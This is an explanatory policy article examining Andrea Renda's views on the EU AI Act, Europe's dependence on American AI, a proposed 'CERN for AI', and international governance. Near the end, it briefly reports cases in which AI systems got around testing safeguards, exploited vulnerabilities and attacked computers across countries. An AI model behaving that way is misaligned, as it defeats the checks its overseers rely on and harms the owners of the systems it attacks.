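Renda also thinks regulators should use AI to improve oversight, but the published interview contains no examples. The AI Office could plausibly use a language model to search hundreds of pages of a provider's documentation for gaps and contradictions. Its staff would still have to judge whether the provider's safety tests were adequate, and they might be relying on a model made by a company they supervise.

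## What does Renda think the Act needs beyond enforcement?

Renda does not expect the AI Act to make Europe a leader in AI, however well regulators enforce it. In his August 2025 interview with Funcas, he said that the Act "tries to build an ecosystem of trust", but that an "ecosystem of excellence" also needs investment, infrastructure, access to data, cloud services, connectivity and skills. Both terms come from a 2020 European Commission policy paper. Trust depends on rules that protect safety and fundamental rights, while excellence means being able to develop competitive AI. A hospital may trust a tool for reading scans because its provider met the Act's requirements, but those requirements do not give a European start-up the money or computing power to build one.

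### Dependence on American technology

Private investment in AI reached €62.5 billion in the United States in 2023 and about €9 billion in the EU and Britain together, according to figures in Renda's 2024 paper. Britain accounted for €3.5 billion of the €9 billion, so the 27 EU countries attracted less than a tenth of the American amount.

Renda told Funcas that over 80% of Europe's cloud services come from American companies and that around 95% of the AI models Europeans use come from the US. The published interview gives no source for either figure. His 2024 paper cited an estimate by the Council's research team that American developers were building 73% of the most advanced language models and Chinese developers another 15%. The 73% and 95% figures could both be right if a few American products dominate the European market, since the first is a share of models built and the second is a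 share of models used.

The 95% figure may be out of date, however. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. The same article cites firmer evidence of the general problem from the UN's scientific panel on AI. The US has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else.

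Renda said the dependence "wouldn't be a problem if the U.S. remained a friendly ally". On 12 June 2026, the U.S. government cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models, as Caudron recounts in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that access had returned on 1 July. A company that had built CV-screening software on one of those models would have needed a replacement. Once the high-risk rules apply, such a company might also have to repeat its conformity assessment.

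The Act does not address this problem, and Renda said that independence from the US is not its goal. He thinks complete technological sovereignty is unachievable and would concentrate on cloud infrastructure and AI models, where Europe depends most on American companies. Similarly, the Carnegie Endowment recommended in 2025 combining strict standards with an "aggressive industrial policy", and Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, called on the EU to reduce its dependence on advanced American models. Caudron disagrees, arguing that Europe should leave the race for the most powerful models and concentrate on useful ones.

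### The proposed European AI initiative

Renda's main remedy is a large public programme, often called a "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory that European countries fund together. His 2024 paper proposed merging several existing plans into one programme to develop trustworthy AI for science, industry and public services by 2035. It would cost €100–120 billion over seven years, which the EU, member states and private foundations could fund. He told Funcas that the market would not fund some of the most useful work, noting that less than 1% of venture capital in AI had gone into sectors like energy.

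The programme would also help companies apply the Act. Renda points out that trustworthiness means different things in different uses, and that researchers, companies and governments need far more detailed guidance than they have. For example, human oversight of a diagnostic tool might require a doctor to review each result, but reviewing each action of a fast-moving robot would be impractical. The programme could develop design practices for each use and specify the documentation that deployers should receive. This would partly make up for the missing standards, although it would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

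The timing is a weakness. Renda expected some research to start in 2025 but the main results only by the end of 2034, seven years after the rules for listed high-risk uses begin. He also wanted to link the programme to the AI Office, even though the office would have to supervise any general-purpose model the programme developed.

According to the think tank ICFG, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a "CERN for AI" on 18 July 2024, a week after Renda's paper appeared. Renda told Funcas that the Commission had picked up his idea in its Competitiveness Compass, an economic strategy. But he credits earlier proposals in the paper, including one that a network of AI laboratories had promoted since 2018, so his influence is hard to judge. In February 2026 two AI professors, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, were still calling for a single European research centre and warning against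 a diluted version, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Regulation and innovation

Renda told Funcas that regulation "is not an innovation killer" when it is "properly written." He added that both technology giants and start-ups want better regulation, not less.

The best-known challenge to this view is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who warned that the EU was falling behind in AI. An analyst at HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, welcomed the report's emphasis on simpler rules and warned that overly strict ones could make the EU lose talent, start-ups and investment. The EU wants 75% of companies to use AI by 2030, but the analyst put the share at 11%, mostly larger firms.

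That gap is weak evidence against the Act. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so compliance costs cannot explain it, although the prospect of those rules may have discouraged some firms. HCSS also mentions smaller companies' limited resources and the technology's complexity.

Industry's demands partly support Renda's claim about what companies want. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus* (2026), asked for an Act that companies could apply in a "credible, predictable and workable" way across sectors. The European AI Forum (2025) complained that EU rules hold back European AI companies and asked for consistency and legal certainty as well as simplification.

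But many companies want fewer obligations too. Heiko Willems, of the employers' group at the EESC, an EU advisory body, said that the proposed Omnibus did not bring the relief and clarity companies had hoped for. He called for an end to duplicate obligations, which would mean both better regulation and less of it. *A Digital Omnibus*, a European Parliament study (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), separates administrative simplification from changes of substance. Letting a company file one form instead of two makes a law cheaper to follow, while removing a duty to test for bias changes what the law protects.

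Renda defends only well-written regulation, so his argument does not show that the Act itself is harmless. A provider that cannot tell what level of accuracy to aim for may delay a product or leave the market. In his 2024 paper, Renda wanted an assessment of whether regulation would make trustworthy AI more expensive or slow its arrival on the market. The Good Lobby (2026) suggests that the Omnibus, which was meant to simplify the rules, may have complicated them even further. The effect of the high-risk rules on innovation will be measurable only after they apply.

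### The Act's influence abroad

Renda told Funcas that the Act would be difficult to replicate elsewhere, and that "many other countries were giving up on regulating AI" while the EU was working on it. He was discussing the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide or other governments copy them, as several did with the EU's data protection law.

The remark about other countries was too sweeping even then. Six months earlier, he and his co-authors at the Forum had described binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, as well as planned AI laws in Brazil and India. Kerry and colleagues wrote that Brazil's planned law resembled the EU's.

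American states have also passed laws since:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for reporting, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

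Renda's description fits the US federal government better. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for early access to advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues.

The state laws support his view that the Act is hard to copy. They resemble the Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models but do not reproduce its product-safety system for uses such as CV screening. California's reporting rules draw on the state's own expert report and the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the summary of the Forum's July 2026 meeting.

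Renda also said that "the best hope we have for the Brussels Effect right now is Donald Trump", because American deregulation was leading many companies and investors to see the EU as more stable and trustworthy. No known figures show such a shift. Companies that lose access to American models can choose Chinese rather than European ones. The cut-off of June 2026, the clearest reason so far to doubt American suppliers, was an act of government control, not deregulation.

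The EU has also become a less stable place for AI developers because it changed the Act's timetable days before the high-risk rules were due. According to Uuk, the New York Times described the Act in September 2026 as a former blueprint that had become a cautionary tale. The European Commission still says the Act positions Europe "to play a leading role globally". Renda is more cautious. According to Funcas' summary of the podcast, he warned that its global influence may be limited without stronger investment and capacity for innovation.

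### Problems outside the Act

In the same interview Renda called for a "renewed digital social contract", with more accountable companies, smarter governments, a stronger civil society and citizens who understand digital technology better. He wants civil society groups to have the tools to examine algorithmic systems.

He named disinformation as the biggest risk to society. He also fears that companies will automate entry-level work and later lack experienced staff. He criticised "so-so automation", which cuts both costs and quality, as when a chatbot replaces a customer service agent. The Act deals with only part of this. It requires labels on some generated content and sets requirements for recruitment software, but it does not stop employers from replacing junior staff with AI. In the published interview, he does not explain how governments should bring about the new social contract.

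### A network or a central body

In February 2025, Renda, Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and Andrew Wyckoff called efforts to consolidate international AI governance in one place "premature and ill-suited" to such a fast-changing technology. They preferred a network in which governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers work through many forums, so that if one forum fails, the others can continue.

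Their main example is the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies became the basis for a G7 code of conduct in late 2023. The OECD then developed a way for companies to report how they apply the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group supporting it. The authors also compare AI governance to that of the internet, which has no central governing body. They concede that the internet's design helped harmful information spread and left security weaknesses that engineers had to fix later.

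This position implies that European standards and codes should be compatible with those used elsewhere. A developer could then reuse much of its G7 reporting when it follows the EU's code of practice. Kerry and colleagues note that the Act gives strong preference to international standards, and that the main international committee on AI standards has members from 59 countries. In practice, a company operating worldwide may still have to follow both ISO/IEC 42001 and the separate European standard on quality management.

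The Forum's two 2026 articles add anonymous remarks from its meetings. At the April meeting, some participants said the Act's standards could become a global benchmark even though organisations outside the EU have little influence over them, according to Tanner and colleagues. Others suggested documents that match the requirements of different frameworks, so that a firm complying with one could see how far it already meets the others. At the July meeting, some participants counted the first CEN-CENELEC standard for the Act as a success. One speaker said the UN's most plausible role was like that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks.

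Supporters of a central body want more than coordination. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have called for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a call for stronger control of the most advanced models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders who signed the call want mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

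The EU has backed the initiative. According to Uuk, three AI policy groups also urged EU leaders in November to support an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada had proposed. Renda is not known to have commented on either proposal.

The incidents of summer 2026 strengthen the case for a central body. A model can attack computers in several countries within hours, and the members of a network of voluntary forums learn only what companies and governments choose to share. A common inspectorate with a right of access could investigate the whole incident. Setting standards for recruitment software or medical devices is less urgent and depends more on local law, so the network model suits it better.

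But the US and China did not join the Finnish and Norwegian call, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) points out. Without them, an inspectorate would have no right to enter the laboratories that build most of the advanced models. Kerry and colleagues had warned that geopolitical tensions could slow a central body. The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, though von der Leyen said it would take time.
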